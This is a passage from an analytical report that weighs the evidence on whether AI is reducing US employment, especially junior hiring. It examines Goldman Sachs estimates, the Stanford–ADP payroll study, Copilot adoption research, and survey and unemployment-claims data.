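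The sharpest disagreement is over job openings. In May, Peng and Walker found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's substitution score was associated with 12% fewer openings, relative to the occupation's 2019 average. The same day, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported little link between AI exposure and falling job postings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The U.S. labor market is healthier now than when ChatGPT launched*, attributes the difference to the New York Fed's use of a single exposure score. That may well account for the weak link, but it doesn't address the New York Fed's other finding, that postings for highly exposed roles began to fall before ChatGPT existed. Peng and Walker's comparison with 2019 can't settle this point because it doesn't show when openings began to decline.

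### Net jobs and the claim about hiring

The 16,000 figure is a net change in jobs. Readers could easily mistake it for a count of people whom employers decided not to hire, because CBS News placed it beside Keum's claim about reduced hiring. In a month like December 2025, employers could have produced this net change by hiring 0.3% fewer people or laying off 0.9% more, and Peng's employment figures would have been the same either way.

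The estimate gives Keum some indirect support when compared with layoff announcements. Peng's figure for substitution comes to 300,000 jobs over a year, while employers blamed AI for about 82,000 cuts from January 2025 through March 2026. If both numbers are roughly right, most of the loss happened without an announced AI layoff. Those losses could be unfilled posts, or layoffs that companies made quietly or attributed to something else, but the comparison can't separate these.

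Goldman's work on job openings bears more directly on hiring. Walker found in late 2025 that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut openings more sharply that year. Peng and Walker's study found the steepest declines in openings for computer and information workers, sales representatives and office supervisors.

Fewer openings do not always mean fewer hires, though. Peng and Walker point out that the occupations most exposed to substitution had some of the worst labor shortages in 2022. An employer with ten vacancies and only five suitable applicants can withdraw five vacancies and still hire all five applicants. They think something like this happened across the economy. They calculated what share of job seekers would have to change occupation for openings to be equally plentiful in every occupation, and by 2026 that share had fallen slightly below its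 pre-pandemic level. They wrote that AI's first stage had been "fortuitously timed", and they expected the next to require workers to adapt more.

### What Goldman found about younger workers

The negative effects appear to fall largely on younger, less experienced workers, according to Goldman Sachs. The evidence, reported in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg 2026), compares workers under 30 with those aged 31 to 50. In the occupations most exposed to substitution by AI, the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had widened sharply from its pre-pandemic average. The pay gap had widened too, and it was about 3.3 percentage points larger for each one-standard-deviation increase in substitution exposure.

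Neither result divides the 16,000 jobs by age, so they don't show how many would have gone to young people. "Under 30" is also an imprecise measure of who is junior, since it includes people with eight or more years of experience. Unemployment among young people can rise because employers stop hiring beginners or because they dismiss their newest staff first.

A hiring freeze alone wouldn't obviously widen the pay gap between beginners and experienced staff, since employers could hire fewer beginners and pay them as before. The wider gap suggests that employers value beginners less relative to experienced staff. This could be because AI does some of the beginners' work, which would fit Keum's argument, or because AI makes experienced staff more productive and raises their pay.

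### Goldman's later estimates

A week after the CBS News article, Goldman's recurring *AI Adoption Tracker* put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, attributed the improvement to data-center construction, which was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month. These jobs are separate from the 9,000 a month from augmentation in Peng's estimate. If Goldman reached 11,000 by subtracting the construction jobs from the losses, the loss everywhere else was about 20,000 a month, more than April's net loss.

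The May tracker also showed a slight positive correlation, across industries, between AI adoption and unemployment among workers under 30. Young technology workers were an exception, since their unemployment rate was back in line with that of the whole technology workforce. By December it was higher again. Rates for such a small group fluctuate a lot, so neither reading is strong evidence on its own.

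Goldman's report *Is AI Impacting Global Labor Markets?*, dated 19 August 2026, looked beyond the United States. It found that since the second half of 2022, job openings had grown more slowly in industries more exposed to automation by AI. The relationship was strongest in Germany, Australia and the United States. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) quotes Goldman's economists as saying that generative AI "may have led companies in highly exposed industries to reevaluate their hiring plans". This is closer to Keum's claim than the April estimate is. The economists were right to say "may", because the period begins before employers could have reacted to ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022.

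In the August report, call-center employment was 39% below trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. Employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting had also fallen well below trend. A decline in several rich countries at once makes a purely American cause, such as a change in US tax law, less likely. It doesn't rule out offshoring, since companies in all three countries can move call-center work abroad.

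Goldman also analyzed more than 800 occupations and found the strongest pressure on entry-level workers, according to the London newspaper City AM. But a summary by the school-staffing company Kelly Education puts the overall drag on annual headcount growth at only 0.1 percentage point for a 10% exposure to AI in the United States, France and Canada. If that held for all of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls, it would amount to about 13,000 jobs a month, between the April and May estimates. According to the August report, as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, the hiring headwinds are "clearly visible" but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

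By late October, Goldman said in a memo that the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. The December tracker found drags on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also found that industries that use more AI had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. Goldman called this relationship statistically significant.

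The December result improves on exposure scores in one respect, because it is based on companies' actual use of AI. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and one under pressure to save money might adopt it and freeze hiring for the same reason. The industries that adopted early may also have had other troubles in common. When Lichtenberg wrote about the December tracker, the latest monthly estimate was still the 11,000 from the spring. All of these figures describe what has already happened, unlike the bank's forecast, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in October in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

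### Jobs building data centers

Goldman's estimate of the construction jobs that data centers have added since 2022 rose from 212,000 in May to 319,000 in December. Taken at face value, the increase is about 18,000 jobs a month, more than either estimate of AI's net job losses. This comparison alone doesn't establish that AI now creates more jobs than it destroys.

The subtraction fails partly because the 319,000 is a gain relative to construction in general, not a headcount. It covers the kinds of construction that data centers need, such as electrical contracting, but some of those electricians work on other buildings, such as hospitals. Others may have left house-building for better-paid work on data centers. Such moves raise employment in one part of construction and lower it in another, so the gap between them widens without any new jobs.

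The 319,000 is also a total since 2022, while the 11,000 is a monthly rate in 2026. If the 11,000 already allows for construction, as the explanation for its fall suggests, subtracting the construction jobs again would count them twice. Comparing the 319,000 with Goldman's tally of AI-attributed layoffs would also be misleading, because that tally omits unfilled posts.

Most of the gains also won't last. The American Edge Project, which Lichtenberg cites, expects the data-center boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent jobs in operations. Even a sound net figure for the whole economy that accounted for all this wouldn't test what Keum said about juniors, because a call center that has stopped hiring beginners won't resume just because a contractor in Louisiana hires more electricians.

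## The employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations

Keum's claim is about junior workers, but Goldman's estimate of lost jobs has no breakdown by age. Testing the claim requires employment figures by age within each occupation, and the government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, is too small to provide them. It covers about 60,000 households, but since 2021 it has reached only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month. With so few, the estimated number of young developers often swings by 20% or more from one month to the next.

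Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records instead. All three work at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. Their records come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. The title compares young workers to the caged birds that once warned miners of poisonous gas. The paper first came out in August 2025, and the revision of August 2026, with data through June 2026, has six main findings:

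1. There is no sign of widespread job displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. In the most exposed occupations it grew by about 4%.
2. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
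3. The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving.
5. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment is flat or rising.
6. Employers have adjusted the number of people they employ more than base pay.

### The sample and the exposure scores

Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with ADP records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because companies often join and leave ADP, and a new client could look like a burst of hiring. They counted between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month and sorted them into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, using age as a stand-in for experience. To cover earlier years, they used a smaller sample of firms with records since January 2018.

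ADP translates more than 7,000 standardized job titles into official occupation codes. About 30% of the records have no job title, and in the latest version the researchers filled in many of the missing titles from the same worker's earlier or later records. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% with the filled-in titles included and by 8% without them.

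The main exposure scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. They used GPT-4, with human ratings as a check, to judge how susceptible each task in the O*NET database was to language models, and then combined the tasks into a score for each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the occupations into fifths by this score. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists and chief executives. The least exposed fifth includes warehouse laborers, maids, plumbers and home health aides.

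### What the 19% means

The calculation behind the 19% is simple. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

relative gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Suppose that 1,000 young people worked in exposed occupations in November 2022 and another 1,000 in less exposed ones, and that by June 2026 the numbers were 890 and 1,100. The exposed group would then be 210 workers, or 19%, smaller than the other. Of those 210, only 110 come from a fall in employment in the exposed occupations. The other 100 are jobs that these occupations would have added if they had grown as fast as the less exposed ones.

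This doesn't mean that 110 people lost their jobs, either. The group also shrinks when employers don't replace the people who turn 26, as in Iscenko and Millet's example of a hiring freeze. If ages were evenly spread, about nine in ten of the original 1,000 had turned 26 by June 2026, and all of them could still be in work. The 890 are mostly different people, many of whom were still studying in 2022.

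The gap can also exaggerate the harm to young people as a whole. Suppose that exposed occupations and other occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and then 100 newcomers who would have become clerks become health aides instead. The exposed group falls to 900 and the other group rises to 1,100, a gap of 18%, although just as many young people have jobs as before. Some of this may have happened in the ADP sample, where total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Even so, young workers did worse than older ones, whose employment grew in every age group, and by 11% among those aged 35 to 40.

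### Comparing occupations with a regression

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the gap with a regression across more than 600 occupations, separately for each age group:

% change in employment = a + b₂Q₂ + b₃Q₃ + b₄Q₄ + b₅Q₅ + controls

Q₅ equals 1 if an occupation is in the most exposed fifth and 0 otherwise, and the other Qs are defined the same way. The least exposed fifth has no term, so a is its growth and b₅ is the difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths. Larger occupations get more weight. The controls are other characteristics of the occupation, such as the share of its workers with a college degree.

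The table gives b₅ in percentage points for the firms observed since 2018.

| Age | No controls | Controlling for college share |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Without controls, only the estimate for the youngest group is statistically significant. In the larger sample of firms observed since 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 also have a significant shortfall, of 7.4 points. Older workers have no comparable gap, as the researchers say, but the gap may extend past age 25.

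The employment shortfall for the youngest workers doesn't depend on the technology industry. In the larger sample it is 19.3 points, compared with 19.0 when computer occupations are excluded and 16.6 when technology firms are. The estimate also changes little after controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or how easily people can do it from home. With five other measures of AI exposure, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13%.

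### Controlling for firm-level shocks

Young people in exposed occupations may simply work for companies that have had a bad few years. To allow for this, the researchers compared occupations within the same firm. With the notation slightly simplified, their model is:

log E[y(f, q, t)] = α(f, q) + β(f, t) + γ(q, t)

Here y is the number of young workers that firm f employs in exposure fifth q in month t, and E is its expected value. The term α accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs. The term β captures anything that changes employment in all the firm's occupations by the same percentage that month, which is what "controlling for firm-level shocks" means. The term γ is the remaining change in a fifth's employment since late 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth in the same firms.

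A bank might have 100 young workers in the most exposed jobs and 20 in the least exposed. If high interest rates lead it to cut both groups by 10%, to 90 and 18, β accounts for the whole change and γ is zero. If it instead ends up with 80 and 18, employment has fallen by 20% in the most exposed jobs and by 10% in the least exposed. Then γ is log(0.80 ÷ 0.90), or about −0.12. This is a fall of 12 log points, which equals a relative decline of 11%.

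This control can't remove a shock that hits some occupations harder than others inside the same firm, such as the end of a boom in hiring programmers. It can also remove part of AI's effect, because β absorbs any drop in hiring that AI causes across all kinds of workers at a company.

### From 13% to 16% to 19%

The three versions of the study have headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%. The first two come from the within-firm regression and the third from the simple comparison without controls, so together they don't establish a steady rise.

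In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the 13% was a relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations after controlling for firm-level shocks. The 16% in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth in the same way, using firms that had at least 10 young workers in every month. (The underlying estimate was 15 log points, which is strictly a fall of 14%. The 16% matches the same difference measured the other way round, as how far the least exposed fifth stood above the most exposed.)

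The next table compares the two measures. For August 2026, the last column applies the stricter rules that the researchers used to choose firms in 2025.

| Version | Data through | Headline | Simple gap | Within-firm estimate, most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% | −11.7 log points |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | — | −15 log points |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | 19% | −5.3 log points |

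Measured on a comparable basis, the simple gap rose from 15% to 19% in eleven months. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth has shrunk to less than half its original size and is no longer statistically significant. If there were no real difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time.

The within-firm estimate for the second most exposed fifth, which includes sales managers, financial analysts and graphic designers, has been steadier. It was −10.5 log points in August 2025 and is −12.8 now, and both estimates are significant. When the researchers included many more small firms, they found significant declines in both fifths, of 6.8 log points in the most exposed and 11.3 in the second. So there is still evidence of a decline within firms. If AI exposure were driving it, one would expect the largest decline in the most exposed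 occupations, but the decline is larger in the second fifth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that, of their estimates, the within-firm ones were the most sensitive to improving the match between ADP's occupation codes and the exposure scores and to filling in missing job titles. They moved to the simple gap because it requires no modeling choices. That is a fair reason, but the new headline measure, unlike the old ones, doesn't account for firm-level shocks. In a public summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that the sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused.

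### Automation, complementarity and pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate kinds of AI use. Anthropic uses its AI model, Claude, to sort conversations by the kind of work involved and how people use the model. A request to format a document counts as automation, while working through several drafts of a marketing plan with Claude or asking it for an explanation counts as augmentation, which the researchers now call complementary use.

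In occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was under 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and under 1 point for those over 40. Complementary use of AI had no clear relationship with employment among young people and a small positive one among workers over 40.

This is the study's best evidence for substitution. If companies were only moving wage money into AI, as Matos suggested, such a close match between the decline and the kind of AI use would be surprising. But the index records what people ask Claude, not how employers use it. For example, its March 2025 release lists general maintenance and repair workers among the occupations with the most complementary use, possibly because householders ask how to fix a tap.

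The researchers also found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labor force. It fell least in the states where people use Claude least. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but heavy-use states probably differ in other ways too, including in their industries.

Base pay changed little by age or exposure, and starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. But Goldman Sachs found that the pay gap between younger and older workers had widened in occupations that AI could take over. Both findings could be true, because base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, and Goldman's younger group was everyone under 30.

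### Reasons for caution

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. They measured how far employment in exposed and less exposed occupations has diverged, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the divergence.

Education is the most important control. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%, so comparing occupations by AI exposure partly means comparing graduates with everyone else. Controlling for college share cuts the youngest group's shortfall in the table of estimates by age by about half, from 17.9 points to 9.1. In the larger sample of firms, the shortfall shrinks from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

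If something unrelated to AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates, which control for education, are closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimates are better. The researchers treat the two as the ends of a range. Trouble among graduates can't be the full explanation, though, because even in occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

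Part of the divergence also came too early for AI to have caused it. By mid-2020, early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. Relative employment in the most exposed fifth has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had roughly reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 came afterwards.

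The researchers argue that a return to normal should have stopped at that point, but the decline went on for more than three years. This is a good argument against the pandemic as the sole explanation. But these figures imply a relative decline of about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT came out, so whatever caused the decline before November 2022 may have continued to cause it afterward.

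In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note from February 2026, the same researchers reported that with firm-level controls the decline becomes notable only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably explain at least part of the fall before then. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that starts in 2024 than of an earlier one, since few employers could have reorganized their hiring around a chatbot within weeks of its launch.

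The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey with results through 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 2.2 points for workers aged 22 to 25, and its margin of error includes zero. The ADP figure for the same two years is 13.2 points.

| Industry group | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
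| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |

The two sources give similar figures for the white-collar industries at the top of the table, though these industries account for 34% of young workers in the ADP sample and 22% in the survey. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau has changed how it weights the survey's respondents, and it advises against comparing totals across years. With unweighted counts of respondents, the survey's overall gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points but is still far below ADP's.

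The divergence therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but there is little basis for applying the 19% figure to all young Americans. ADP's sample has few firms with under 10 employees and no new firms, so it would miss young people who found work at start-ups. The payroll records are confidential, so outsiders can't check them, though they can download the results by occupation. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab.

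### The monthly dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research update the main series each month in a public Canaries Dashboard. The dashboard uses roughly the same method as the paper and covers about 25,000 firms that have five years of ADP records. The five-year window moves forward every month, so the set of firms changes slightly.

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note updated on 10 August, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year since November 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. By April 2026, where the note's data end, those rates compound to a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7%. For workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

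The dashboard's reading of 22 July 2026 has more recent rates for young women and men separately.

| Ages 22–25 | Since November 2022, per year | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is falling slightly faster than before. But their employment in the least exposed occupations has weakened by more, and for young women it is now falling there too. The gap between the two groups of occupations therefore widened more slowly over the past year than it had on average since 2022, especially for women. AI is unlikely to have caused a downturn in occupations such as cleaning and warehouse work, so something else must also be making it harder for young people to find jobs.

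## Whether the fall comes from less hiring or more layoffs

Imagine a firm with 100 junior workers. Every year 24% of them leave, and the firm hires 24 replacements. Then it cuts its hiring to 16 a year and lays off no one:

juniors next year = 0.76 × juniors this year + 16

The firm has 92 juniors after one year, about 86 after two and about 81 after three. If this continues, the number levels off at about 67, because 24% of 67 is about 16.

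Now suppose the firm still hires 24 people a year but also lays off eight juniors every year. The number of juniors again falls to 92, then 86, then 81. An employment figure, such as the Stanford team's 19% gap, therefore can't show whether employers hired less or laid off more. Keum's central claim is that they mostly hired less, and testing it takes data on who joined and left each firm.

In the version without layoffs, the number of people leaving also falls, from 24 in the first year to about 22 in the second and 21 in the third, but only because the firm has fewer juniors to lose.

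### Firms that adopt generative AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 66 million workers at 281,111 American firms from 2015 to early 2025. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from the data company Revelio Labs, which sorts every position into one of seven levels of seniority. They counted the bottom two levels as junior, so their junior group, unlike those in studies that use age, can include a 40-year-old who has just changed careers.

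Hosseini and Lichtinger identified firms that had adopted generative AI by looking for job advertisements seeking people to install it. A keyword search picked out 603,152 of 198.8 million advertisements, and a language model narrowed these to 131,845 that sought someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. Any firm with at least one such advertisement counted as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters made up under 4% of the firms but 16% of the employment. The method misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT without any formal plan, which probably makes the difference between adopters and other firms look smaller than it is.

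The study compared the change in employment at firms that adopted AI with the change at other firms, a method called difference-in-differences. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it had fallen by about 9% at adopters relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than elsewhere, as it had for years.

The fall in junior employment came mainly from less hiring. After 2022, the average firm that adopted AI hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, relative to other firms. It also lost 1.1 fewer juniors per quarter, whereas more layoffs would have increased losses.

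Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in hiring as about 80%, because adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter and the average firm in their sample had hired 5.06. This percentage is misleading, since adopters are about five times the size of other firms. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is closer to a 25% cut in their junior hiring. An 80% cut would also be hard to reconcile with the 9% fall in employment, because it would mean about 12 fewer junior hires a quarter, or 72 over six quarters, at firms that each employed only about 225 juniors.

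Separations fell about as much as expected from the worked example. Adopters lost roughly 12 juniors a quarter, so 1.1 fewer is a drop of about 9%, close to the drop in the number of juniors. The chance that a given junior would leave therefore seems to have changed little. These are rough calculations from averages over the whole period.

The junior group can also shrink because juniors are promoted, which benefits them. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the quarterly promotion rate rose at firms that adopted AI, but only by 0.033 percentage points. For a firm with 200 juniors, that is about one extra promotion every four years.

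LinkedIn profiles could hide layoffs, because people like to announce a new job but may be slow to record that they have lost one. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the profiles again in April 2026, about a year after their data end, so people had some time to update them.

The greater difficulty is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm that needs to save money may advertise for an AI specialist and stop recruiting graduates in the same month, but the first decision may not have caused the second.

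### A test that doesn't depend on firms' choices

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) separates the effect of less hiring from that of more layoffs. It studies GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests and explains code, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of American programmers. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works at Microsoft's research arm.

All these firms already stored their code with GitHub, which reviewed their contracts on a regular schedule. In a large firm, lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool before developers can install it. Their approval is easier to get when they are already meeting to review the GitHub contract. The schedules existed before GitHub began selling Copilot to companies in January 2023, so the timing of a firm's review should have been unrelated to its hiring plans.

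A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The review had changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been much larger than the 7.6% average. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

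Separations didn't change measurably. Neither did the number of technical workers in the first year, since 16 fewer hires a quarter is only about 0.2% of the average firm's 8,000 employees. Someone who looked only at employment in these firms would have concluded that Copilot had no effect.

The fall in hiring was mostly in junior jobs that consisted largely of writing code. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers held steady overall, but firms hired about 13% fewer from outside, so the contrast between juniors and seniors is slightly less clear than the headline result suggests.

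Raymond and Dillon checked whether reviews could have reduced hiring for some other reason, such as taking place when budgets were tight. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. A general squeeze on budgets should have affected accountants as well.

This is the best evidence for Keum's claim, because it comes close to showing that AI itself reduced junior hiring while separations stayed level. But it is one study of one product, in one line of work, at large firms. It ends in June 2025, before the makers of rival tools such as Claude Code and Cursor began selling versions for large companies, and firms with more capable tools might respond differently. The estimates also cover only the first year after a review, and an employer that starts by hiring fewer people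 could still lay off others later.

### Payroll and government records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured hiring and departures separately in the August 2026 version of their payroll study. For each age group and level of AI exposure, they counted the people who had joined a firm over the past twelve months and the people who had left, and divided each count by the number employed at the start of that period.

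Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen for workers of all ages and at all levels of exposure to AI. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young people because of AI, separations should have fallen less in the exposed occupations. Instead, a gap in hiring opened after 2022 between young workers in more and less exposed occupations.

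The number of 22-to-25-year-olds in a group of occupations can also shrink because more of them turn 26 or move to less exposed occupations. The researchers measured both and found no meaningful change. But they show the hiring and separation rates only in a chart and don't calculate how much of the 19% comes from each.

The researchers also considered whether a general hiring slowdown might hit young workers in exposed jobs harder even if employers treated everyone alike. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later, and employment at ages 22 to 25 depends heavily on new hiring. This is a version of the hiring freeze that Iscenko and Millet described. But the researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and other jobs differ much less in their dependence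 on new hiring.

Comparing beginners with experienced recruits in the same occupation is a better test of whether employers have shifted away from hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a close version of this comparison by calculating the junior share of new hires by state and occupation. Between 2019 and 2025, this share fell by 1.06 percentage points more in occupations with an AI exposure score one standard deviation higher.

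That is what Keum's claim implies, but the shift is small and part of it came too early for ChatGPT to explain. The difference was already 0.48 points in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month. It was 0.43 points in 2018, which suggests 2019 was an unusually good year for juniors in exposed occupations. Measured from 2018, the fall to 2025 would be about 0.6 points.

Government records support the result on hiring. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used administrative data that link workers to their employers. In the most exposed fifth of industries and states, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments. Tucker found that a drop in hiring was the main cause.

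The agreement matters because Tucker's data don't depend on which companies buy payroll services from ADP or which workers keep a LinkedIn profile. But Tucker measured exposure by industry and state, not by occupation, so a young receptionist and a young programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed. Tucker also describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which is surprisingly fast for employers responding to a new technology.

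Researchers have found the same pattern in Sweden, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds fell substantially at employers with high AI exposure, while the change in separations was about a quarter as large. Swedish law generally requires employers to lay off their newest workers first, so if employers had responded to AI with layoffs, juniors would have been among the first to lose their jobs.

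The legal cost of dismissal can't be the whole reason employers cut hiring instead of laying people off. It is a natural reason in Sweden, where dismissing people is difficult and firing costs, which Keum studies, are high. But employers in the United States can dismiss people far more easily, and the American studies show much the same thing.

### Young people starting new jobs

The studies so far look at employers, but a March 2026 working paper by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, looks at young people. They used the government's Current Population Survey, which interviews the same households in successive months, to calculate a job-finding rate for people aged 22 to 25, based on how many reported a job they had not had the month before. They calculated this rate separately for highly exposed occupations and for occupations with no measured exposure.

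Their exposure score combines what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for at work. It gives more weight to uses that automate a task. Computer programmers, customer service representatives and data-entry workers score near the top, while cooks and lifeguards score zero.

About 2% of young people started jobs in the unexposed occupations each month, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT came out, entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such fall among people over 25.

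They call the 14% "just barely" statistically significant, so a slightly different sample of households could have given a result that wasn't significant. People also make mistakes when reporting job changes in surveys. Young people who didn't enter exposed occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

The labels in the chart of job starts were also swapped in the first version of the paper, TechInformed reported. The chart therefore appeared to show that entry into exposed occupations had held steady and entry into unexposed ones had fallen. Anthropic corrected the error on 8 March.

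Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations. The survey they used classifies unemployed people by their last job, so its count of unemployed programmers includes those who were laid off but not graduates who have never found a programming job. Flat unemployment is therefore some evidence against layoffs but little evidence against a fall in hiring. Even the evidence against layoffs is limited because, for exposed workers of all ages, their method would detect a relative rise of about one percentage point but could miss anything much smaller.

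The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used the same survey to study the fall. According to a summary of *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, employment fell mainly because fewer people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce. This mattered more than layoffs or a lower chance of unemployed people finding work. At this age, many people who enter work from outside the workforce are coming from full-time education.

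### Layoffs that separations can hide

Most of these studies measure separations, which include quits as well as layoffs. When hiring is weak, people have fewer jobs to move to and quit less often. Total separations can then fall even if layoffs rise.

The possible error is large because quits far outnumber layoffs. If quits in December 2025 had been 10% lower, layoffs could have been almost 18% higher without changing their combined total.

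*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that since the arrival of large language models, job switching has fallen more among workers with high AI exposure than among others. Less switching suggests fewer quits, so the fall in separations among exposed young workers in the Stanford study could hide some increase in layoffs.

Unemployment insurance claims are a better guide to layoffs, because people who quit usually can't claim. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026), which covers claims up to May 2026, found no statewide surge in claims and no statistically significant rise in the share from workers in AI-exposed occupations.

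According to The Next Web (2026), the researchers found that unemployment claims from college-educated workers in jobs highly exposed to AI rose after ChatGPT's release and were still elevated in May, while claims from college-educated workers in less exposed jobs didn't change. Claims also rose sharply among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the researchers found no outsized increase in any age group.

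This suggests that layoffs account for part of the fall among some exposed workers, but not especially among the young. It fits Keum's wording quite well, since he spoke of the main channel, not the only one. The claims data are incomplete for juniors, though, because people need a record of recent earnings to qualify for benefits. Someone who loses a first job after a few weeks may not appear in the data.

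The evidence that young workers have lost out mainly through reduced hiring is strong, because it comes from LinkedIn profiles, company payrolls, government employment records and a household survey, which have different faults. The studies are not all independent, since Raymond and Dillon also used Revelio's data, and Anthropic and the Dallas Fed used the same survey. The evidence that layoffs of juniors have not risen is weaker, because few of the studies separate layoffs from quits, and the best direct measure covers only one state.

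### What job advertisements add

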